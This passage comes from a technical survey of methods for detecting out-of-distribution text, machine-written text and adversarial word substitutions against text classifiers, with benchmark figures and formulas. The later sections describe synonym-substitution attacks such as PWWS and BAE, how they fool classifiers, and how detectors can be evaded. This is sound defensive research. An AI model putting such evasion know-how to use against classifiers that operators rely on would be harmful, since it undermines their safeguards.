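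Prompting Mistral-7B worked even better on the SST-2 sentences than on the longer film reviews. Its AUROC on SST-2 was 82%, compared with 54% for nearest neighbours. The prompt listed topic, style, meaning and other possible differences but never mentioned sentiment, so the model apparently inferred from its normal examples what they had in common. It failed to do this for encyclopedia entries, where its AUROC was between 45% and 57%.

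The gains from better pooling were just as uneven. AP-OOD, the detector from Hofmann and colleagues, distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 97.5%. In their tests on a translation model, one out-of-distribution dataset consisted of news sentences from the same translation workshop as the training data, and no detector they tried scored above 71% on it. AP-OOD scored 56% when it used embeddings of the input. The language models in both tests were small by 2026 standards.

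On the toxic texts used by Ganguly and colleagues, standard detectors that classified 95% of one class correctly typically got more than 80% of the other wrong. On attack prompts, that error rate was between 95% and 100%, which is no better than guessing.

### A ceiling for every detector

A better method could fix some of these failures, but detection has a limit that depends only on how much the two sources overlap. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived this limit for telling machine-written text from human writing, and it holds for any two sources.

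Let $P$ be the distribution of normal texts and $Q$ that of foreign texts. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set $A$ of texts:

$$d = \max_A \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big).$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Once a detector has a threshold, it flags a fixed set of texts. The share of foreign texts it catches is $Q$ of that set, and the share of normal texts it flags is $P$ of the same set. Their difference can't exceed $d$, so

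$$\text{share caught} \le \text{false alarm rate} + d.$$

The AUROC is the area under the curve of the share caught against the false alarm rate $x$. At best, the curve starts at a height of $d$, rises in step with $x$ and stays at 100% once it gets there:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-d} (x + d)\,dx + d = \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

For various distances this gives:

| Distance $d$ | Highest possible AUROC | Most caught at 1% false alarms | Fewest false alarms when catching 95% |
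|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 31% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 91% | 5% |

These limits apply to any detector that judges texts one at a time, including a perfect one with unlimited computing power.

A detector can reach the ceiling in special cases. Suppose one film review in ten mentions a streaming service that has since closed. In next month's reviews, one in ten mentions a new service instead, and nothing else changes. The distance between the two sets of reviews is 0.1. A detector that gives its highest score to reviews naming the new service and its lowest to those naming the old one has an AUROC of exactly 59.5%, the ceiling for that distance.

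Even the best detector usually stays below the ceiling. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector based on the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ attains the bound. It does so at one threshold, but not necessarily along the whole curve. When the share of comedies rises from 50% to 60%, as in the first section's example, the distance is also 0.1, but the best possible AUROC is 55%.

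### Overlap or ignorance

Nobody can compute the total variation distance between two real sources of text, but the ceiling also works in reverse. If any detector achieves a given AUROC, the distance must be at least

$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1 - \text{AUROC})}.$$

On the pairs with "and false is not true" added, the oracle scored 99.9%, so the distance is at least 0.95. That is too large for overlap to explain why confidence scored 60.5% and perplexity 44.5%. These two detectors failed because nothing in the normal texts indicated that they should look for this phrase. The same explanation applies to the seven of the eight challenge sets with oracle scores above 97%.

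The distance is less clear for the edited film reviews. It must be at least about 0.33, the smallest distance at which any detector could match the oracle's 77.5%, but it could be much larger because the oracle only counts words. The random-word headlines, for example, have the same word frequencies as the real ones, so a word-counting oracle should score close to 50% on them, although any reader could pick them out.

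Comparing two genres in MNLI also helps separate errors caused by overlap between the sources from errors caused by the detector's limited information about them. When GPT-2 was trained on fiction and the out-of-distribution texts came from the magazine *Slate*, its perplexity had an AUROC of 81.6%, but when the genres were swapped, the AUROC was 60.6%. Overlap can't explain this 21-point difference, because it is the same in both directions and the oracle did about equally well both times, at 92.7% and 94.2%. Perhaps *Slate* covers such a variety of subjects and styles that a model trained on it can also predict fiction fairly well.

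Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem even after training on many examples. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on others. With false alarms held to 1%, they caught far fewer machine-written texts on the other benchmarks than on their own, and in several cases almost none. On each benchmark, a detector trained on that benchmark did much better, so the human and machine texts could be told apart. The failing detectors were also highly confident. One rated 60% of 5,000 human-written texts, from ten subject areas held out of training, as almost certainly machine-written.

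### What a batch of texts adds

The ceiling applies to single texts, and a set of texts from the same source can reveal much more. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution, and those of foreign texts are higher by 0.25 standard deviations on average. For one text the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 57\%,$$

and at a 1% false alarm rate the detector catches about 2% of foreign texts. The average of 100 scores varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the same shift now amounts to 2.5 standard deviations:

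$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 96\%.$$

At 1% false alarms, the test now catches 57% of foreign batches, and with 400 texts per batch it catches 99.6%.

Chakraborty and colleagues derive a general rule that the number of texts needed grows as $1/d^2$, so halving the distance quadruples the batch. The rule describes the harder cases, such as the normal distributions above, although they present it as a requirement. If one foreign text in ten contains a phrase that normal texts never use, a batch of 30 has a 96% chance of including it. For shifts of this kind, the number of texts needed grows only as $1/d$, so if one foreign text in a hundred contains the phrase, a batch needs 300 texts rather than thousands.

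They also tested the idea on machine-written text. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 73% on single passages and 97% on pairs from the same source. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise 73% to only about 81%, so something else probably contributed. Perhaps the same passages appeared in both the training and the test pairs. Longer passages also raised some ready-made detectors from around 50% to 90%. A long text works somewhat like a batch of sentences, although sentences on one topic resemble each other and so add less than independent texts would.

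A batch test can detect a change without identifying which texts are odd. Even when the average of 100 scores reveals a change, the individual scores still have an AUROC of 57%. The test also weakens quickly when the foreign texts are mixed with normal ones. If only ten of the 100 texts are foreign, the average moves a tenth as far, and the batch AUROC falls back to 57%. Restoring it to 96% would take 10,000 texts, including 1,000 foreign ones.

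Averaging also requires a score that responds to the shift, and a large batch can help to find one. The oracles described above learned from texts labelled as normal or foreign. An operator without such labels can train the same kind of classifier to tell a pile of old texts from a pile of new ones. If the classifier beats guessing on texts held out of training, the piles differ, and its most heavily weighted words suggest how. This should work well if most of the new texts are foreign, but poorly if only one in a thousand is.

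*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found a similar benefit for detectors of AI-written text. Detectors with fixed training did poorly on text from language models missing from their training data, while versions that could also use unlabelled text from the new source stayed accurate. The commercial detector Pangram also had trouble with new language models, but improved considerably after an update in May 2026. According to the paper, Pangram's developers find labelled examples of the new text and retrain the detector, which works but causes a delay.

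### Whether a small shift needs an alarm

A more sensitive detector isn't necessarily more useful. The RoBERTa classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, 0.6 percentage points more than for sentences from film reviews. A perplexity detector would have flagged nearly all of these Yelp reviews for no benefit. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* suggests that when a shift mainly affects the background, adapting the classifier to the new domain may be better than detecting the foreign texts.

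However, accuracy held up less often than this pair suggests. It rose on three of the twelve background shifts and fell on nine. The table lists them by the change in accuracy. SNLI, MNLI and RTE all contain sentence pairs, and the other collections contain reviews:

| Normal → foreign texts | Change in accuracy (points) | Confidence AUROC | Perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → RTE | −22.6 | 78.7% | 94.6% |
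| SNLI → MNLI | −12.2 | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| Yelp → SST-2 | −9.3 | 85.9% | 98.9% |
| MNLI → RTE | −8.3 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | −6.3 | 82.6% | 96.9% |
| Yelp → IMDB | −5.0 | 61.8% | 86.6% |
| MNLI → SNLI | −4.4 | 56.1% | 75.7% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | −1.8 | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| IMDB → Yelp | −0.1 | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 → Yelp | +0.6 | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| RTE → MNLI | +2.2 | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| RTE → SNLI | +6.9 | 45.1% | 81.2% |

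Confidence worked best on the five pairs where the classifier lost the most accuracy, with an AUROC above 75% on each. On the other seven it stayed below 68%. Perplexity shows no such pattern, scoring 98.7% on a shift that did not hurt the classifier and 68.0% on one that lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points. For someone who only wants to protect the classifier, the weakness of confidence scores on background shifts is therefore partly an advantage. The paper plausibly attributes this weakness to well-calibrated classifiers staying confident about out-of-distribution texts that they label correctly.

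This protection is still weak. On the most harmful shift, from SNLI to RTE, a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign pairs also flagged 61% of the normal ones. Confidence fails completely when a classifier is confidently wrong, as on the HANS pairs. The evidence for a general rule is also limited, since it comes from twelve pairs and one kind of classifier.

Average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on a minority of texts. The paper cites a toxic-comment classifier whose accuracy was 34.2% lower than average on the worst-affected group, with comments grouped by the religion, sex or other identity they mentioned. Models that write text can produce irrelevant output. Hofmann and colleagues recount an earlier finding about a summarisation model trained on BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Many people would call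 the change from BBC to CNN a small shift, since both publish news in English.

Normal text also changes over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* simulated how changes in human writing between 2010 and 2020 would affect detectors of AI-written text. Detectors trained on writing from 2010 got worse over the decade and increasingly mistook human texts for machine-written ones. An operator who sets a detector to react to very small shifts should expect false alarms from ordinary changes in language.

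The best way for an operator to protect a classifier against small shifts is probably to run a batch test, then check the classifier's accuracy. If the test shows that the incoming text has changed, someone can label a few hundred of the new texts and measure how often the classifier is right. This takes much less work than reviewing every flagged text, and it shows directly whether the change has hurt accuracy. It doesn't help with rare anomalies, which barely move a batch's average and seldom appear in a sample of a few hundred.

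## Detectors trained on examples of anomalies

The word-counting oracles separated the pairs ending in "and true is true" almost perfectly because they were trained on examples of that change. An operator can't collect examples of anomalies nobody has seen yet, but may have examples of other anomalies. A detector trained on these learns which of the many differences between texts to look for. But it then depends on how well the examples cover what arrives later, and someone has to replace them when they go out of date. Developers also train classifiers on known attack prompts, which a later section covers.

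### Outlier exposure

Suppose the developer of the film classifier also has a large pile of Wikipedia sentences. Outlier exposure keeps training the classifier on film reviews but adds a penalty for confidence about the Wikipedia sentences. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

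The first term is the usual training loss, which falls as the correct label $y$ gets a higher probability. The second term falls as the probabilities for an outlier $x'$ approach an even split over the $K$ labels. With two labels, an outlier that the classifier labels with 95% confidence adds 1.52 to this term, and one at 50% adds 0.69, the minimum. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term and was 1 in the experiments on text. The finished detector still uses maximum softmax probability, so it takes no more compute to run than before.

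Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on three text tasks, then fine-tuned them with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. They tested each network on ten other collections, including image captions, emails, weblogs and business reviews:

| Normal texts | AUROC, before → after | False alarm rate at 90% recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% → 97.7% | 42.4% → 4.9% |
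| Short questions (TREC) | 82.1% → 99.3% | 43.5% → 0.8% |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 61.6% → 89.3% | 74.9% → 27.3% |

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) used a modified loss to lower the false alarm rate for newsgroup posts further, from 4.9% to 0.6%.

On film reviews, outlier exposure also helps detect background shifts, which an ordinary classifier's confidence mostly misses. AUROC rose from 54% to 86% when the foreign texts were IMDB film reviews, and from 54% to 93% when they were Yelp reviews. The background cancels out of the confidence only if it is irrelevant to the training goal. Outlier exposure makes it relevant by training the classifier to use anything that separates its normal texts from the outliers.

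The classifier can learn useless cues. If the reviews were all in lower case and the Wikipedia sentences were not, it could reduce the penalty by looking for capital letters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that first making the outliers look more like the normal texts significantly improved text detectors. The outliers didn't have to resemble the anomalies in the test, and books from Project Gutenberg worked about as well as Wikipedia (90.1% against 89.3% on the film-review task).

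The variety of the training outliers mattered more, at least for images. A classifier of ten kinds of object detected anomalies better when these outliers came from 30 other categories rather than ten, but using more than 50 barely helped. Images distorted with random noise were useless as outliers because the network memorised the noise.

Outlier exposure helped least when the anomalies were close to the normal data. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC over eight foreign image collections from 66.5% to 90.6%, but on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene it raised AUROC only from 61.5% to 63.1%. The text experiments didn't test whether it also helps less with an unseen topic from a familiar source, because all ten foreign collections came from other sources.

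A classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs may also get worse at labelling unfamiliar inputs that are harmless. Li and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier, one of them with outlier exposure. That copy was better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy was over 10% lower on images whose appearance had changed while their labels still applied. It was also less accurate on normal images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the error rate on normal images rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, but they didn't report accuracy on images whose appearance had changed.

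Neither paper measured this drawback on shifted text. The film-review results suggest that it could occur there, because IMDB reviews are also positive or negative, and outlier exposure worked by making the classifier less confident about them. Lower confidence may not change the label, but if an operator sends doubtful texts to a person for review, that person would have more to check.

### An "anything else" class

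Outlier exposure still leaves the classifier with only its known labels. A film-review classifier trained this way should give a tax form a 50% probability of being "positive", but it may give a mixed review the same probability. Adding a third logit for "anything else" separates the two cases, and the softmax probability of that class becomes the score. Logits of 4, 4 and 0 for the mixed review would give "anything else" a probability of 1%, while logits of 1, 1 and 5 for the tax form would give it 96%.

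Lang and colleagues list several text detectors of this kind, and others that use a separate classifier trained to tell normal texts from foreign ones. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease photographs, describes the extra class as an upper bound "of sorts" on what a detector can achieve when its developer has labelled examples of the anomalies.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra class for outliers, then tested it on pictures from other categories in the same collection. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers conclude that the extra class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the anomalies that appear in use.

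This is a severe test because it uses only two categories of outliers, and the results on variety suggest that a broader set would have covered more. But even when Hendrycks and colleagues trained the extra-class design on their own large sets of outliers, it still did worse than outlier exposure with the ordinary labels.

### Outliers written by a language model

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried artificial images as outliers. These raised one classifier's AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real images raised it to 97.2%. The researchers left text out of this comparison because the generators of 2018 couldn't produce it reliably.

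Large language models can write the anomalous texts used to train a detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to generate out-of-distribution (OOD) texts. For near-OOD texts, which they define as texts from the same domain as the normal ones but of a different class, the prompt included normal texts as examples. Normal examples would have been misleading for far-OOD texts, so the model first wrote a few far-OOD examples, and a second prompt used these to generate many more. A filter then removed texts that were invalid, repetitive, or much too long or short.

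They used the results to train a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters to choose between two ordinary labels and an extra class. One set of detectors took online comments as normal and labelled them toxic or not. The other took a chatbot's answers to questions about unethical behaviour and labelled them harmful or not. For comparison, Abbas and colleagues trained the same model on real foreign texts, and ran four detectors that see only normal texts: softmax confidence, energy, ReAct and DICE. The table gives the share of foreign texts that each detector missed when 95% of normal texts passed:

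| Normal texts | Foreign texts | Best of the four | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems (far) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Programming tasks (far) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Film-review sentences (near) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments | Machine-written hate speech and harmless statements (near) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot answers | Maths problems (far) | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
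| Chatbot answers | Programming tasks (far) | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot answers | Answers on sex, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Chatbot answers | Answers on discrimination and hate speech (near) | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

In a ninth test, they added a single layer to a reward model, which scores chatbot answers, to distinguish ordinary conversation from maths and code. Accuracy was 94.8% after training on synthetic outliers and 95.2% after training on real ones.

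The perfect scores are weak evidence that training on outliers helps, because maths problems differ from online comments in so many ways that a detector based on embedding distances would probably have caught most of them without any outliers. The comparison didn't include such a detector. On the near-OOD texts, synthetic outliers clearly helped, but real ones worked much better. The last row shows that a detector can miss half of the anomalies even when it is trained on real examples.

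The operator also has to know what kind of anomaly to ask for. Abbas and colleagues wrote a prompt for each task and trained a separate detector for each pair, so the table shows results for an operator who correctly predicted the kind of anomaly, such as maths problems. They also tested one kind that the detector had not been trained on. A detector trained on synthetic maths problems and synthetic hate speech missed none of the programming tasks. This is the closest text counterpart to the experiment with keyboards and porcupines, and it fits the same pattern, since a programming task is much more like a maths problem than like a comment.

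The extra class sometimes made the ordinary labels less accurate. When the foreign texts were answers on sex, drugs and weapons, training with generated outliers lowered accuracy on the normal answers from 83.5% to 68.9%, and training with real outliers lowered it to 73.5%. A separate detector avoids this loss, but the operator then has to run two models. In the test with comments and film-review sentences, the separate detector missed 8.1% of the film-review sentences, compared with 10.2% for the extra class, and the original classifier kept its accuracy of 92.0%. When a cheaper generator, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, wrote the outliers, the detector with the extra class did only slightly worse, missing 13.6% of the film-review sentences.

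### Machine-written text from new subjects

Detectors of machine-written text are useful for studying how trained detectors perform on new material, because researchers can easily produce labelled examples of human and machine writing. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a benchmark of human and machine texts from ten sources and 27 language models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 80.1% of the machine-written test texts. The researchers then trained it ten more times, each time leaving out a different source and testing on it. The detection rate fell to 58.8% on average, ranging from 86.6% on posts from a debating forum to 27.4% on news texts. The average AUROC was still 93.4%.

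The 58.8% overstates how well the detector would do on a new subject, because the threshold for each source was set using that source's own human-written texts, which an operator wouldn't have. The detector rated 60% of the human-written texts as more than 95% likely to be machine-written, so any threshold below 95% would have flagged most human authors. It scored 99.4% of all texts within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but was right about only 69% of those.

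Testing on a different benchmark exposed an even larger failure that the AUROC didn't show. A detector trained on the MIRAGE benchmark had an AUROC of 92.0% on the academic texts in another benchmark, FAID, but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding training data from other benchmarks didn't solve this. Three ways of pooling the data all lowered the AUROC on FAID, to between 76% and 83%.

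A few labelled examples from the new source helped somewhat. With ten human and ten machine texts, an adapted detector caught 62.5% on average. Combining it with the original detector raised this to 69.0%, but the researchers chose this combination from several because it scored best on the same test. In another test, increasing the number of examples of each kind from five to 50 made almost no difference.

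Further training on a full set of labelled texts helped more. A detector trained on theses and abstracts, but not on English-exam essays, sorted such essays into human-written, machine-written and mixed with 72.7% accuracy. The further training raised this to 91.5%.

### Treating human text as the outlier

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, blame such failures on the idea that human writing is a single class. Any training set covers only some of the subjects and styles in which people write, while the output of language models is more uniform. They therefore treat machine text as in-distribution and human text as OOD. One version uses Deep SVDD, which trains the network to place machine texts close to a fixed centre $c$ by minimising

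$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i - c\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of machine text $i$. A text far from the centre then counts as human.

To support the idea, they prove that if human writing is much more varied in deployment than in the training set, there is a classifier that does almost perfectly on the training distribution and badly in deployment. But the theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a classifier.

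The experiments give better support for the asymmetry. Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 93.8% when trained only on machine texts, compared with 69.6% when trained only on human texts. The full method still uses human examples, even though it is built on the idea that nobody can sample human writing properly. It adds a second loss that pushes human and machine texts apart, which raised the AUROC to 98.3%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one class correctly, the error on the other fell from 33.7% to 8.9%.

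Zeng and colleagues compare the 98.3% with 89.0% for an ordinary classifier on the same data, an earlier release of MAGE. But the plain RoBERTa in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* reached 98.2% on that benchmark, so most of this advantage may come from comparing the method with a weak classifier. On unseen subjects, Zeng and colleagues report 97.9%, while the plain RoBERTa averaged 93.4% with one source left out. The method may have a real advantage there, but the two tests split the data differently, so these figures can't establish it.

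The method also depends on machine-generated text staying the same. On text from language models that were not represented in its training data, the AUROC was 93.4% and the error rate was 25.8%, clearly worse than on unseen subjects.

### New language models and changing human writing

*Hitting a Moving Target* measured how quickly this dependence becomes a problem, using scientific abstracts rewritten by language models. A detector trained on sentences from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of gpt-oss-120b's sentences, while detectors tested on the same model they were trained on nearly always caught more than 89%. Pangram was nearly perfect on older models, but when OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the new model's abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written. In its own test from that time, Pangram reported 99.5%. The researchers can't fully explain the difference,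 but suggest that their prompt and the length of the texts may have contributed. Pangram released an update about two months later.

Their alternative retrains the detector on incoming texts without waiting for labels. Suppose the method starts with a collection of known human abstracts and 1,000 new ones of unknown origin. It estimates how many of the new ones are human, say 700, and sets aside the 700 that look most human. It treats the other 300 as machine-written, trains the detector to distinguish them from the known human abstracts, and repeats the process with the improved detector. The resulting detector identified text from unfamiliar language models nearly as well as one trained on labelled examples, and sometimes better. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The method needs a batch with enough similar machine texts, so it can't help with a single odd document.

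Human examples also go out of date, and they are harder to replace. In the researchers' simulation of changing human writing, a detector trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A version retrained on unlabelled texts from each year stayed at about 90% but was worse at catching machine text.

Anyone can generate machine text as soon as a new model comes out. But text written since 2022 may come from a language model, so a developer who wants recent human examples may have to pay writers for them. The researchers point out that paid writing also differs from what people write on their own.

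## Detecting word changes made to fool a text classifier

Swapping three words in a film review leaves its topic, style and length the same, so detectors built to find out-of-distribution text have few differences to detect. But the attacker chose those words to change the classifier's output, so they tend to be unusual in other ways. Some detectors check how rare the words are, some examine the text's embedding, and others test how the classifier's output changes when a word is missing.

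### Synonym substitution

In a synonym-substitution attack, the attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces some words with others of similar meaning until the label changes. Software can automate the search. (The next section covers attacks on large language models through their prompts.)

These attacks can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 93.4% of IMDB film reviews correctly. An attack called PWWS reduced its accuracy to 41.0%.

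In one example, the classifier rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier then rated the text as negative with 56.3% confidence. Both replacements come from a list of synonyms, but neither fits the sentence well.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

"Odoriferous" is also much rarer than "sweet", and Mozes and colleagues found that this is typical. When PWWS attacked the IMDB classifier, the words it removed had appeared about 1,000 times each in the training reviews, and their replacements about 80 times (both figures are geometric means). Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution, tries to reverse the attack:

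1. It selects every word that is rarer in the training data than some cut-off.
2. For each of these, it collects words of similar meaning and picks the most common one. If this is more common than the word in the text, it makes the replacement.
3. It runs the classifier on the text before and after these replacements, and raises an alarm if confidence in the original verdict has dropped by more than a threshold $\gamma$.

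If $x$ is the text as received, $x'$ the version with common words, and $y$ the label the classifier gave $x$, the alarm condition is

$$p_y(x) - p_y(x') > \gamma.$$

In the example, after the detector restored "smart" and "sweet", the classifier's confidence in "negative" fell from 56.3% to 0.1%. An ordinary review with a few rare words should keep its label when the detector replaces those words, because they seldom determine the label.

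With $\gamma$ set to flag about 10% of normal texts, the detector caught 76% to 92% of altered IMDB reviews, depending on the attack. On the much shorter sentences of SST-2, it caught 57% to 75%. The detector needs some attack examples to choose the frequency cut-off, and Mozes and colleagues generated theirs with a simple attack from earlier work.

The method works less well when the replacements are not rare. An attack called BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and in later tests the detector's AUROC against it was only 60% to 71%. Mozes and colleagues also tried restricting attacks to replacements as common as the original words, which made the attacks much less effective because there were fewer words to choose from.

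### Robust density estimation

Those later tests come from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022), which uses embeddings to detect altered texts. The method starts from Mahalanobis distance and fits a separate normal distribution to the embeddings of each label's training texts. If an attack changes the classifier's label for a review from "positive" to "negative", the review should then look unusual among negative reviews.

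Fitting these distributions directly is unreliable. Each embedding has 768 numbers, and in some directions the variance of the training texts is only around $10^{-12}$. A deviation of 0.001 in such a direction would add $0.001^2 / 10^{-12} = 1{,}000{,}000$ to the squared distance, which averages only 768 for normal texts. Outliers in the training data also distort the estimates.

Robust density estimation deals with these problems in turn. First, kernel principal component analysis reduces each embedding to the 100 features that vary most among the training texts. These features can be linear or nonlinear functions of the original numbers. Next, the minimum covariance determinant method searches for the most tightly packed subset containing slightly more than half of the training texts, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset alone. The detector then flags a new text if its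 probability density under the fitted distribution is too low.

Discarding the directions in which embeddings vary little could hide some anomalies, but it suits this task. An attack has to move the embedding along the directions that separate the labels, and a fine-tuned classifier's embeddings probably vary a lot along them.

Yoo and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. Their method had the highest AUROC in 29 of them, and in the last it lost to the frequency method by 86.6% to 86.7%. Some results for BERT classifiers were:

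| Texts | Attack | Perplexity | Frequency method | Plain density | Robust density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | PWWS | 71.7% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| IMDB reviews | BAE | 67.3% | 70.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| News items (AG News) | PWWS | 89.5% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| News items (AG News) | BAE | 73.0% | 71.3% | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| Review sentences (SST-2) | PWWS | 73.4% | 86.7% | 78.4% | 86.6% |
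| Review sentences (SST-2) | BAE | 67.0% | 60.3% | 76.8% | 81.0% |

The method needs no examples of attacks, and fitting it takes about 25 seconds. But it misses many altered short texts. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal SST-2 sentences, it caught only 48% to 66% of the altered ones when the classifier was BERT.

How well a detector works also depends on when the attack stops. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text close to the boundary between two labels, where few normal texts lie. Yoo and colleagues therefore tried a stronger attack that moved texts further beyond the boundary. Their density detector's AUROC on IMDB fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, while the frequency and perplexity detectors improved because the stronger attack had to change more words. An attacker with full access to the model could evade the density detector altogether, but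 the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and preserved less of the original meaning.

Distances can also help detect other kinds of change. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) trains a classifier on the distance between a text and the nearest training text with the same predicted label, measured using embeddings from several models. On IMDB reviews, this classifier detected misspellings, swapped words and paraphrases better than earlier text detectors did, but unlike robust density estimation, it needs examples of attacks for training.

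### Removing words one at a time

The third approach tests how much the verdict depends on each word. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and run the classifier again. If $y^*$ is the label of the full text and $z_y$ the logit for label $y$, the score for word $i$ is

$$\text{WDR}_i = z_{y^*}(x \setminus x_i) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_y(x \setminus x_i),$$

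where $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without that word. The score measures how far the original label is still ahead, and a negative score means that removing the word changes the verdict.

In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the classifier label the review positive. The scores were:

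| Word removed | Original review, labelled negative | Altered review, labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The classifier still labels the original review negative when "worst" is removed, because the rest of the text supports that label. It labels the altered review positive only because of the swapped words, and removing either of them restores the correct label.

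The detector sorts all the word scores and passes them to a set of decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained these on 1,500 normal IMDB reviews and 1,500 altered only by the PWWS attack. The trained detector also worked on other attacks, datasets and classifiers. It beat the frequency method in 22 of 28 combinations, usually by a wide margin when the attack was BAE.

It did worst on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. In a text of ten words, a single word often determines the classifier's label even when nobody has altered the text, so unaltered texts can produce the same pattern as altered ones.

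In a test by Mosca and colleagues, lowering the detector's threshold raised the share of attacks caught from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. They suggest this change for operators who can't risk missing attacks, and consider the drawback small because precision, the share of alarms that are correct, barely changed. But half of their test texts were attacks. Where attacks are rare, nearly all alarms come from normal texts, so such a change would mean about 70% more alarms.

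The method is also slow. A text of 200 words takes 201 runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one with each word removed.

### Detectors that need fewer runs

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) reduces this computation by masking only the 20 words that most affect the classifier's decision, as ranked by gradients. It masks them one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves each time. A small neural network trained on normal and altered texts then uses the pattern of movements to classify the text. Masking only five words preserved over 98% of the performance.

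Masking a word moved the embeddings of altered texts about twice as far as those of normal texts, even when the word was picked at random. The whole text therefore seems to become less stable, not just the swapped words. Choosing which words to mask by gradient still gave better detection.

The detector's accuracy averaged 88.5% over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, ranging from 75.5% to 96.8%. Tuck and Verma's tests only partly support their claim that it generalises to new attacks without retraining. When trained on misspellings, it had an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of attacks caught) of 94.3% on the same kind of attack, but 64.9% on one that swaps whole words.

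*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only two runs of the classifier and no training on attacks. It uses a ready-made model, ELECTRA, trained on a very similar task: recognising which words in a text another model had replaced. The detector masks the five tokens that ELECTRA rates as most likely to be replacements, then flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes by more than about 30 percentage points.

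In one example, an attack on a sports story made the classifier label it as science and technology with 63% confidence. After masking, the classifier was 98% confident that the story was about sports, so its confidence in the science and technology label had fallen to 2% at most.

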